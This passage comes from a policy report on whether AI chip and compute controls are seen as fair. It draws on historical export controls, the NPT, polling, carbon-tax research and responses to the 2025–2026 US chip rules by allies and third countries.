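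At the same time, the telecoms boom ended, European manufacturers merged into stronger companies, and the dollar was expensive until 2002. Customers ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so two contracts could move a country's share by ten percentage points. In a government survey, American space companies said the controls lost them about $600 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That was less than 1 per cent of their revenue, but the revenue included a great deal of military work, so the loss was heavier for companies that depended on commercial customers.

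The supposedly unrestricted European satellites contained some parts from Aeroflex, an American component maker that agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled electronics without the right licences. Thales Alenia said its suppliers had misled it, and gave up the product line.

Congress reversed course with a January 2013 law that let the president move satellites off the munitions list, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's less strict list. The Defense and State Departments had advised that this wouldn't harm national security. The reform gave allies and American companies most of what they wanted but kept the ban on sales to China, the original target, which suggests that the extra burden on allies had never been necessary.

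### The unequal bargain over nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is more openly unequal than any of these controls. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to get nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, the treaty confirms their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

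States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty haven't pursued disarmament as they promised. India refused to sign the treaty, and Jaswant Singh, one of its leading politicians, defended its 1998 nuclear tests by accusing the existing powers of "nuclear apartheid". Brazil also called the treaty discriminatory and didn't join until 1998.

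India then did better than many countries that had followed the rules. Nephew notes that the United States sanctioned India and Pakistan for their 1998 nuclear tests but lifted the sanctions almost as quickly as it had imposed them, because it wanted to work with both countries. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries formed in response to India's first test, exempted India from its ban on nuclear sales to states that don't accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India put its civilian reactors under inspection but kept its weapons. Pakistan wanted the same exemption but didn't get it.

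No country left over the exemption, which suggests that unfairness alone doesn't make countries leave. Some resentment took the milder form of refusing more duties. Brazil, for example, has declined to accept a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and it said in its 2008 defence strategy that it wouldn't accept further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

Frustrated governments also wrote their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty hasn't removed any warheads. But it gave its members a way to protest while staying in the NPT.

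### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a joint document. The meeting that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without agreement, which had never happened before (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*).

The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American diplomats insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Specific disputes also caused the earlier failures. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

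In each of the three failures, one or two governments blocked a text that most others would have accepted, so these were not three revolts against an unequal treaty. But the old grievance over disarmament was still present in 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames that year's failure on both the Iran war and the five nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. IPS News (2026) reports that the final draft had already weakened much of the language on those powers' obligations. States without nuclear weapons were apparently ready to settle for it.

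Some 190 governments took part, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined the treaty, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving, in 2003. It did so because it wanted a bomb, not because other countries had a better deal. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, thinks governments' support for the treaty is strong in words but weak in action.

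Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty stay because they benefit from it whether or not the nuclear powers keep their promises to disarm. A country that gives up nuclear weapons has less to fear if its neighbours do the same, and they might reconsider if it left. Dozens of members also have American protection, and a country that left would risk its supply of nuclear fuel. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the treaty, but its members have reason to think it helps.

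### Who defies, who substitutes and who complains?

In these cases, how unequally a control treated countries was a poor predictor of how their governments responded. The NPT has different rules for nuclear powers and everyone else, yet only one member has left. The pipeline sanctions lasted less than a year, and four close allies openly defied them. Those allies could supply the goods from their own factories and disagreed with the aim of the sanctions. Most NPT members support the treaty's aim and couldn't easily make a bomb if they left.

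Countries found substitutes when another supplier could provide most of what they needed. France could build a satellite, and Britain could sell India processors. Where no such supplier existed, or switching was too expensive, resentful governments enforced the controls loosely. This was easy to do, since a government only had to ignore companies that didn't apply for American permits.

The same reasoning suggests how third countries might react to chip controls. CoCom's members had a veto, a common enemy and, in the early years, a lot of American money. Malaysia and Brazil have no veto over the November 2026 rule and don't see China as an enemy. They also have no good substitute for Nvidia outside China. If they come to resent the rule, they are more likely to be slow to look for smuggled chips than to defy Washington openly. BIS seems to expect this too, since it has warned governments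 that tolerate evasion.

Technology controls probably look more fragile than they are, because people write more about the ones that fail. The pipeline dispute is famous, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that in 30 years CoCom members had used their right to override a refusal only about 12 times, while they were settling around a thousand cases a year by the 1970s. The Australia Group, an informal association of governments, has coordinated controls on ingredients for chemical weapons since 1985, and few people outside the field have heard of it. A control that gets little attention may be working well, but it may also be that companies ignore it and nobody checks.

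## Do people withdraw support from rules they find unfair?

Polls from 2025 and 2026 show that many more Americans support controls on AI chips than oppose them. But the pollsters didn't ask whether the costs of these controls are shared fairly, so we can't tell from the polls how much support the controls would lose if people thought they were unfair. The best indirect evidence comes from climate policy. People who think a carbon tax is unfair usually oppose it, but making the tax fairer has changed surprisingly few minds.

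### Polls on chip controls

Many people take no side on chip policy when given that option. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey that asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of policies restricting China's access to critical technologies such as AI. More people chose "neither" than approved.

Support looks firmer in the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026). On a single day in June 2026, the institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, asked 1,023 likely voters about three bills in Congress.

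| Proposal | Date | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Neither or not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict China's access to critical technologies | April 2025 | 40 | 17 | 44 |
| Make chip exporters add checks and report diversion (Chip Security Act) | June 2026 | 60 | 15 | 24 |
| Make allied companies follow US rules on chipmaking equipment (MATCH Act) | June 2026 | 63 | 14 | 23 |
| Strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports (AI OVERWATCH Act) | June 2026 | 66 | 13 | 21 |

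The later survey described each bill in one sentence, and a voter who has never thought about chips can easily agree that exporters should report sales to banned countries. The difference between the two surveys therefore doesn't show that opinion hardened in 14 months.

Of the three bills, only the MATCH Act is mainly about what friendly countries must do. It was about as popular as the others, with support from 77 per cent of Republicans, 59 per cent of Democrats and half of independents. But respondents were told that allied companies would have to follow "the same rules" as American ones, which makes the bill sound fair. The question left out that ASML could lose billions of euros in sales and that Dutch voters would have no say.

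The American Compass AI and China Survey (2026) explained more of the debate to its respondents. YouGov asked 1,000 registered voters in early May whether the United States should sell AI chips to China, gave them arguments on both sides, and then offered the compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best. Fifty-eight per cent chose a complete ban, 33 per cent the compromise and 9 per cent unrestricted sales. American Compass is a think tank that campaigns for a ban, but it presented the case for selling reasonably well.

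Americans seem to see AI chips as a special case. In the same survey, 66 per cent of voters wanted President Trump to seek a deal for closer economic co-operation with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that only 34 per cent of Americans favour broad cuts in trade with China, down from 57 per cent in 2021.

### A pause, a limit or a licence

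Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17 but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 to 21. Many people evidently chose the ban over no regulation because they wanted some kind of rule and the ban was the only one offered.

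In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts public support for that call at about 60 per cent.

Questions about compute itself are rarer. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a survey in which people said how far they agreed with a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. The researchers averaged these answers with answers about banning smarter-than-human AI and sentient machines. The resulting score measures general support for banning advanced AI, so someone could score highly without caring much about data centres.

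*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, reports the survey question closest to one about licences. The 1,202 adults surveyed received a briefing and arguments from both sides. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that too much caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79 per cent wanted AI programs that make life-changing decisions, for example about hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test before use. The test would apply to programs of any size, so the result doesn't show what people think of a licence for large training runs.

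Voters also seem willing to accept rules that could put their country at a disadvantage. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. Voters are more evenly divided on working with other countries. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51 per cent wanted the United States to co-ordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act alone (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 2026).

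### The question pollsters left out

The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking who should bear a cost when it had voters choose between helping American companies sell more technology and restricting sales for national security. Voters chose restriction by 64 per cent to 25. Most apparently don't mind if Nvidia loses some business. They might feel differently about losses to a university lab or an honest data-centre company in Brazil, but the survey didn't cover either.

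In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI would increase or decrease inequality between countries. That question is about the fairness of the technology rather than of the rules governing it. Someone who expects AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries could still think that chip controls are fair, or that they make the gap worse.

A survey experiment could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Researchers would describe the same chip rule to everyone, tell one randomly chosen group that small labs and friendly countries bear much of the cost, and compare that group's support with everyone else's. They could tell a third group that the government had exempted or compensated those who would otherwise lose. The experiment would be worth running in Malaysia and Brazil too, since the existing polls asked only Americans, who have less reason to object.

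### Fairness and carbon taxes

A 2022 meta-analysis in *Nature Climate Change* compared how well 15 factors predict support for climate taxes and laws, using 89 datasets covering 119,465 people in 33 countries. The two strongest predictors were whether people thought the policy was fair and whether they thought it would work. Knowledge about climate change was only weakly related to support, and demographic differences mattered little or not at all.

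This is strong evidence that fairness and support go together, but it doesn't show which causes which. A driver who hates paying more for petrol may call the tax unfair because he already opposes it. Distrust could also cause both opinions. Fairbrother's review of this research, *Public opinion about climate policies*, attributes opposition to carbon taxes largely to political distrust. Someone who expects the government to waste the money has a reason to think the tax is both unfair and useless.

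### Rebates that few people noticed

A better test is to make a tax fairer and see whether people like it more. In 2019 Canada put a carbon tax of 20 Canadian dollars a tonne on fuel in provinces without a scheme of their own, and gave most of the money back to households. About 80 per cent of households received more than they paid. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues surveyed people in five provinces up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the rebates arrived (*Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*, 2022). Of those surveyed, 899 answered every time.

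The rebates barely changed support for carbon pricing. In Ontario, support ended within two percentage points of where it had started, and in Saskatchewan it rose by five points, to 32 per cent. Party loyalty mattered far more. At the end, 81 per cent of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan backed carbon pricing, compared with 13 per cent of Conservative supporters.

One possible reason is that people didn't know what they were getting. Only 55 per cent of respondents in Ontario realised they had received a rebate, and the average guess was $149 when the true figure was $217. So the researchers showed a random half of 605 people in the two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct amount on it. Support didn't measurably change, but those who saw the mock-up became more likely to believe, usually wrongly, that they paid more in tax than they got back. Most of this shift was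 among Conservatives.

Switzerland had been returning carbon tax money since 2008 through a discount on health insurance bills, worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. In a survey of 1,050 residents in December 2019, only 12 per cent knew that the public got any of the money. When the researchers showed people the discount, support for the existing tax rose by about 0.19 points on a four-point scale, but support for a higher tax didn't measurably change. Swiss voters narrowly rejected a higher tax in 2021, and Canada scrapped its consumer carbon tax in 2025.

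A government can therefore share costs fairly and get almost no credit for it. The rebates may still have prevented a bigger backlash, since we can't know what Canadians would have thought of the tax without them. But if voters overlook money in their own tax refunds, they are even less likely to notice that a compute threshold exempts a university lab.

### Who should pay for a climate agreement?

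Treaties raise the question of fairness between countries, which is closer to the dispute over chips. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) describes a YouGov survey of 8,500 people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and picked one from each pair. The researchers set each agreement's features at random, including its cost, how countries shared that cost, how many took part and what happened to those that missed their targets, so they could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose an agreement.

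| Change in the agreement | Effect on the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cost to the respondent's country is 1% of GDP instead of 0.5% | −10 |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 |
| High penalty for missing targets instead of none | −5 |

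The way countries shared the cost mattered, but less than the size of the cost. An extra 0.5 per cent of GDP, roughly $54 a month for an American household, reduced support by more than the preferred way of sharing could restore. Changing several design features together could still make a large difference. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, a summary from Stanford University, reports that this could raise American support from 29 to 47 per cent and turn a minority into a majority in the other three countries.

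All the respondents lived in rich countries, and their least favorite way of sharing the costs was to have only rich countries pay. They were about equally happy with charging countries for their emissions and with asking rich countries to pay more than poor ones. They seem to have wanted everyone to contribute something. People in poor countries may have a different idea of what is fair.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the answers. Bechtel and Scheve also asked respondents how much of a gift-card prize they would share with another winner, depending on how much that winner shared with them. Those who matched the other winner's generosity cared almost twice as much about how many countries joined. But effectiveness mattered too. Going from 20 countries to 160 added 20 points among people who strongly supported climate co-operation, and only 9 among those who didn't.

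Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout later tested support for a carbon tax. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* describes their April 2019 experiment with 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and Britain. According to ECONtribute, a German research cluster, people were more willing to bear the costs if other countries contributed too.

This suggests that making chip controls seem fairer at home can make them seem less fair abroad. An American who thinks everyone should do their part may like the MATCH Act because it would make Dutch and Japanese companies give up sales, as American ones have. A Dutch engineer may see the same bill as a foreign government imposing costs on her company. Making allies share the burden could therefore raise support for the controls in the United States and lower it in the Netherlands.

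### Does a fair hearing help?

People may accept a burden more readily if they think the decision behind it was made fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler tested this in Chicago in 1984 by interviewing 1,575 people about the law, and 804 of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to report obeying everyday laws. Their view of legitimacy depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. Tyler's definition of fair treatment included being able to put one's case and dealing with officials who were neutral, polite and apparently well-meaning.

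Tyler relied on people's reports of their own behaviour. Later experiments have given mixed results. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia, to use either the usual police routine or a script that explained the tests and invited drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. In a similar experiment in Scotland, drivers who got the new approach were slightly less satisfied than those who got the usual treatment.

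Unlike a driver, a company that applies for a chip licence may have millions of dollars at stake and lawyers who will notice if a hearing changes nothing. Still, although nobody has measured it, Tyler's findings give some reason to think that putting the rule into effect in November 2026, before the public could comment, caused more resentment than the rule's costs alone would have.

Evidence on international organisations also suggests that procedure matters. In a survey experiment in four countries, published in 2019, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg told people different things about how these organisations make decisions and what they achieve. Both kinds of information affected people's confidence in the organisations, including information about how fair the process and the results were. It would therefore be a mistake to expect good results to make up for a bad process,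 or the reverse.

In later work with Soetkin Verhaegen, the three researchers compared the public with political and social elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Elites generally had more confidence in international organisations. People's trust in their own country's institutions helped explain the gap, which fits Fairbrother's point about carbon taxes. If Brazil joined an international agency to oversee AI training, its diplomats might accept the agency long before its voters did, and some voters might reject it because they distrust politicians in Brasília.

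### How much of this applies to compute?

Nearly everyone who drives or heats a home notices a fuel tax, but the costs of current compute rules are much harder to notice. The Commerce Department's highest estimate for its identity checks on cloud customers was $171.7 million a year, or about 50 cents a year per American if companies had passed it all on to the public. The cheapest climate agreement in Bechtel and Scheve's experiment would have cost an American household about $50 a month. Export controls could add more by raising chip prices, but that increase wouldn't be listed on anyone's bill.

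The climate studies are therefore a poor guide to whether ordinary voters will turn against today's compute rules. Most voters would have to object on someone else's behalf, and they would first have to learn that small labs or Malaysian companies were losing out. Suppose they did learn it, and support for the MATCH Act fell by seven points, the largest effect of cost-sharing in Bechtel and Scheve's estimate. The bill would still have 56 per cent support. The comparison is rough, because choosing between two treaties isn't the same as approving of one bill, but it suggests that unfairness alone wouldn't make a popular rule unpopular.

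A much stricter rule would change this. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades. Patients hoping for new drugs would have something to lose, and so would anyone whose pension is invested in technology companies. The climate research would then be much more relevant, especially its finding that support falls as costs rise, even when people share the goal.

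For current rules, small organised groups probably matter more than mass opinion. A voter has little reason to study a rule that costs her 50 cents, while Nvidia, which took a $4.5 billion charge over one chip, has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. The same has happened with carbon pricing. Fremstad et al. (2022) describe how businesses and other groups that stood to lose from it organised against it over three decades and worked to undermine public support. A complaint about unfairness can therefore affect a rule even if few people share it at first.

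The groups with the strongest case on fairness can't always organise. Academics with four GPUs each have little money for a campaign, and a hobbyist in India whose cloud provider drops him may never find out why. If a large company opposes a rule on behalf of small companies, its argument may be correct, but how strongly it objects doesn't show how much the rule harms them.

### The AI costs that voters do notice

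Voters have been far more vocal about data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments.

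The 27 approved measures included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and four of the defeated ones concerned separate pieces of land in one Ohio town. The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where a project has already caused trouble. But opposition in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, goes well beyond those towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

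Many of the complaints are about who pays. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, links the results to electricity costs and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to anger over utility bills and pollution. Trapnell adds noise and the use of water and land. Perry, Ohio, voted directly on cost-sharing, deciding that developers of very large data centres must give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax breaks.

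These voters objected to the costs of building AI and asked for more rules. With the carbon tax, by contrast, the rule itself creates the cost that people feel. Unfairness can lead people to support or oppose restrictions on compute, depending on whether they blame the company or the regulator.

Some of the new restrictions in effect limit compute. Four Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. That is roughly what 20,000 H100s draw before cooling, and a cluster of that size would take about 145 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The towns weren't trying to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and a developer can build the same data centre in the next county.

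These votes are connected to support for AI safety rules, but they shouldn't be counted as such support. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57 per cent of voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and security standards, with job protections such as retraining for workers. That question didn't mention electricity bills. If developers started paying for their own power plants, opposition to data centres might fade quickly, but the reasons for monitoring large training runs would not change.

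## Have complaints about unfairness changed what governments did?

Critics called two compute rules unfair, and governments blocked or withdrew both before companies had to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, and the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. But large technology companies also opposed both rules, so it's hard to tell how much the complaints about fairness mattered. The countries that now object to the November 2026 chip rule have less support from industry, and so far the United States hasn't changed the rule.

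### Europe's protest

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the European Union's commissioners for technology and trade, said within days that they were concerned. They argued that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" (Davies, *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*). Polish ministers also objected. The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all in the rule's middle tier, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and harm to their own AI industries (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*).

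Antonia Hmaidi of Merics, a German think tank that studies China, told Davies the choice of countries was "baffling". She guessed that the excluded ones were less advanced in AI. She thought excluding them was short-sighted, because Portugal might want large data centres in five years even if it didn't want them yet.

The Europeans mostly objected to their own place in the ranking. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association whose members include American companies such as Microsoft, called the split between EU countries "unfair discrimination". It wanted the new administration to abandon the approach, but it specifically asked for every EU member to be put in the top tier, which would have satisfied Poland but left Brazil and India where they were.

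### What the companies wanted

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia vice-president Ned Finkle said it would do nothing for American security and would control technology already found in gaming computers, according to Euronews' *Biden administration's new rules on exporting AI chips provoke industry pushback*. The Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, had warned a week earlier that a hasty rule could put US companies at a disadvantage. Senator Ted Cruz, an ally of Trump, called the approach heavy-handed.

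Microsoft was less critical at first. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January that the company could comply fully, and the rule gave big American cloud companies an easier route than it gave their foreign competitors. By late February he was asking Trump to change the rule. He named Poland, Switzerland and India among the friendly countries it had put in the second tier, and warned that they would turn to China for AI.

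From then on, the allies, who felt wronged, and the companies, which had a commercial interest, made nearly the same argument. For example, a Polish official who thought the rule insulted his country would have asked the Commerce Department for much the same thing as an Nvidia lobbyist who wanted to sell Poland more chips.

### Why the rule fell

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to start. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". This is the clearest official admission that unequal treatment of friendly countries was a reason to drop a compute rule. But the officials who made it were rejecting a predecessor's policy, so they had strong reason to list every objection they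 could find.

The change of administration was probably the main reason the AI Diffusion Rule ended. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty for large training runs, although few foreign governments had complained about it. Biden's other AI rules were therefore at risk whatever Poland said. Still, the AI Diffusion Rule lasted almost four months under Trump, so its end wasn't automatic, and companies and allies had time to argue against it.

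Nvidia's lobbying can't be the whole explanation either. In April 2025 the same administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and it didn't relent until the summer. Yet in May it gave Nvidia what it wanted on sales to countries friendly to the United States. Nvidia had lobbied on both issues, so the buyers' good relations with the United States seem to have helped in May.

Later events suggest that officials cared more about bargaining than about equal treatment. In late April, Reuters reported that they were considering replacing the tiers with agreements between governments, which would let Washington use chips in trade talks. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and Gulf states were the first to get large new deals. The United Arab Emirates had complained less clearly than the Baltic states but had more to offer. The Bureau of Industry and Security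 gave the UAE licence-free access in July 2026. Its *News and Updates* page cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its support for the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

American officials do use fairness as an argument, but often on behalf of American companies. When BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end Samsung's and SK Hynix's exemptions for their factories in China, it pointed out that no American-owned factory had the same privilege and said the change would put the foreign companies "on par with their competitors".

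The formal repeal took another 18 months. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS didn't repeat the point about second-tier countries. The repeal still treated countries differently. According to Morrison Foerster, it restored older licence requirements for a long list of countries, and the same document added five more countries to the list.

Dropping the rule in 2025 gave Malaysia relief, but it may also have led to the new restrictions in 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the change seemed to open a gap through which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips for subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS replied that those companies had needed licences since 2023, so the link depends on whether some of them used the gap anyway.

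The allies' complaints probably made an already easy decision easier. The public record can't show what would have happened without them, because it doesn't include the private meetings with Nvidia or with European diplomats. Under a Democratic president, the same complaints might have produced a smaller change. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis told Davies that moving a European country to another tier was fairly easy from a regulatory standpoint and depended on political will.

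### Five countries and the November 2026 rule

Two Singaporean ministries responded within hours with a joint statement, saying that the country took its reputation seriously and did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). They were also looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, points out that the rule favours American cloud companies in Singapore over local ones, but the ministries didn't publicly object to that.

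The Singapore government's sharpest complaint was about procedure. The United States has treated the country as a smuggling risk, but Singapore's home affairs ministry said that American investigators had done little to help its own inquiry into suspected chip smuggling, despite repeated requests.

Thailand hardly complained. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was "prepared" and would look more closely at data centres because it didn't want to be a transit point to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect them. Indonesian officials had already raided the local office of Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to help an FBI inquiry, and had found server racks with no processors.

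Malaysia's reaction has changed more over time. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and said the rule would give investors clear direction. He also said he had seen no evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips illegally. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The government later ordered the operators of all 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with Megaspeed or the other companies on the American blacklist.

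By 1 December he was more impatient. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's chips, because Malaysian officials didn't have complete records. He asked parliament how "they expect us to enforce" without knowing who the importers were. His objection is reasonable, since BIS has threatened to punish countries that tolerate evasion, and his request was also an offer to help.

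The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was firmer about China. In an interview published on 24 November, he said it was "fair" for Washington to stop American companies from exporting to China, and that Malaysia would observe such conditions but keep working with Chinese companies (AsiaOne's *US chip curbs won't impact Malaysia's China ties, PM says* (2026)). A week later he told parliament that Malaysia would reject any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets.

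This is less defiant than it sounds. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that the condition Anwar accepted lets American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule instead requires licences for advanced chips going into Malaysia. Anwar was therefore refusing something the rule doesn't require, while his trade minister told companies to comply with the rule.

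Brazil has said the least. The day after the announcement, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that President Lula's government was still assessing the impact. Queiroz (2026) warned in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that the licences could affect the federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer and private data centres that a Brazilian tax scheme is meant to encourage. There seems to be no later official response.

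Brazilians also have the best reason to ask for an explanation. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no reason for listing Brazil, and suggests that the reason may be TikTok's planned large data centre, under construction at the port of Pecém. That is plausible, because ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, is a major buyer of computing power. But Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world. If Pecém is the concern, listing the whole country mostly adds a check on Brazilian companies, including those with no connection to TikTok.

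### Complaint without a new supplier

So far there have been some complaints and a good deal of compliance. None of the five governments has announced that it will switch to Chinese chips because of the rule, but it is too early to read much into that, since a data centre can't change suppliers in two weeks.

Switching to Huawei's chips would also carry a risk. When the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It soon softened the guidance to warn that using them might violate the controls. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local company would install 3,000 Ascend chips, then withdrew her remarks about Huawei within a day. Malaysia's trade ministry said the project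 had no connection to the government.

That episode fits the earlier history of technology controls, in which governments looked for substitutes only when someone could supply good ones. Malaysia evidently judged that Huawei's chips weren't worth a dispute with the US government. If Chinese chips improve, or if BIS is slow to grant licences, Malaysia may decide differently.

Companies and governments can comment on the November rule until 18 January 2027, so it could still be revised. But the five countries lack some of the advantages Europe had in 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google don't need the new licences. In Congress the pressure is for tighter controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

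Those who object to the rule may not even know whom to persuade. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. A Brazilian company will send its comments to BIS, which may have little power to act on them.

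### The fight over SB 1047

In California, the complaint came from people who said they spoke for academics, start-ups and open-source developers. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the time it reached the governor, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered developers who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million.

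On the assumptions used earlier, a fine-tuning run of that size would cost about $42 million. No academic in the surveys had anything like that much compute. State officials could have changed the FLOP thresholds from 2027, but they couldn't have removed the minimum costs, so more efficient algorithms wouldn't have made the bill apply to a small lab.

The critics' better argument was about the models small developers use. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded an AI start-up, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would harm universities and small companies. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down, and she thought they would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. A doctoral student who had never trained anything larger than Pythia might then lose access to the next version of Meta's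 Llama.

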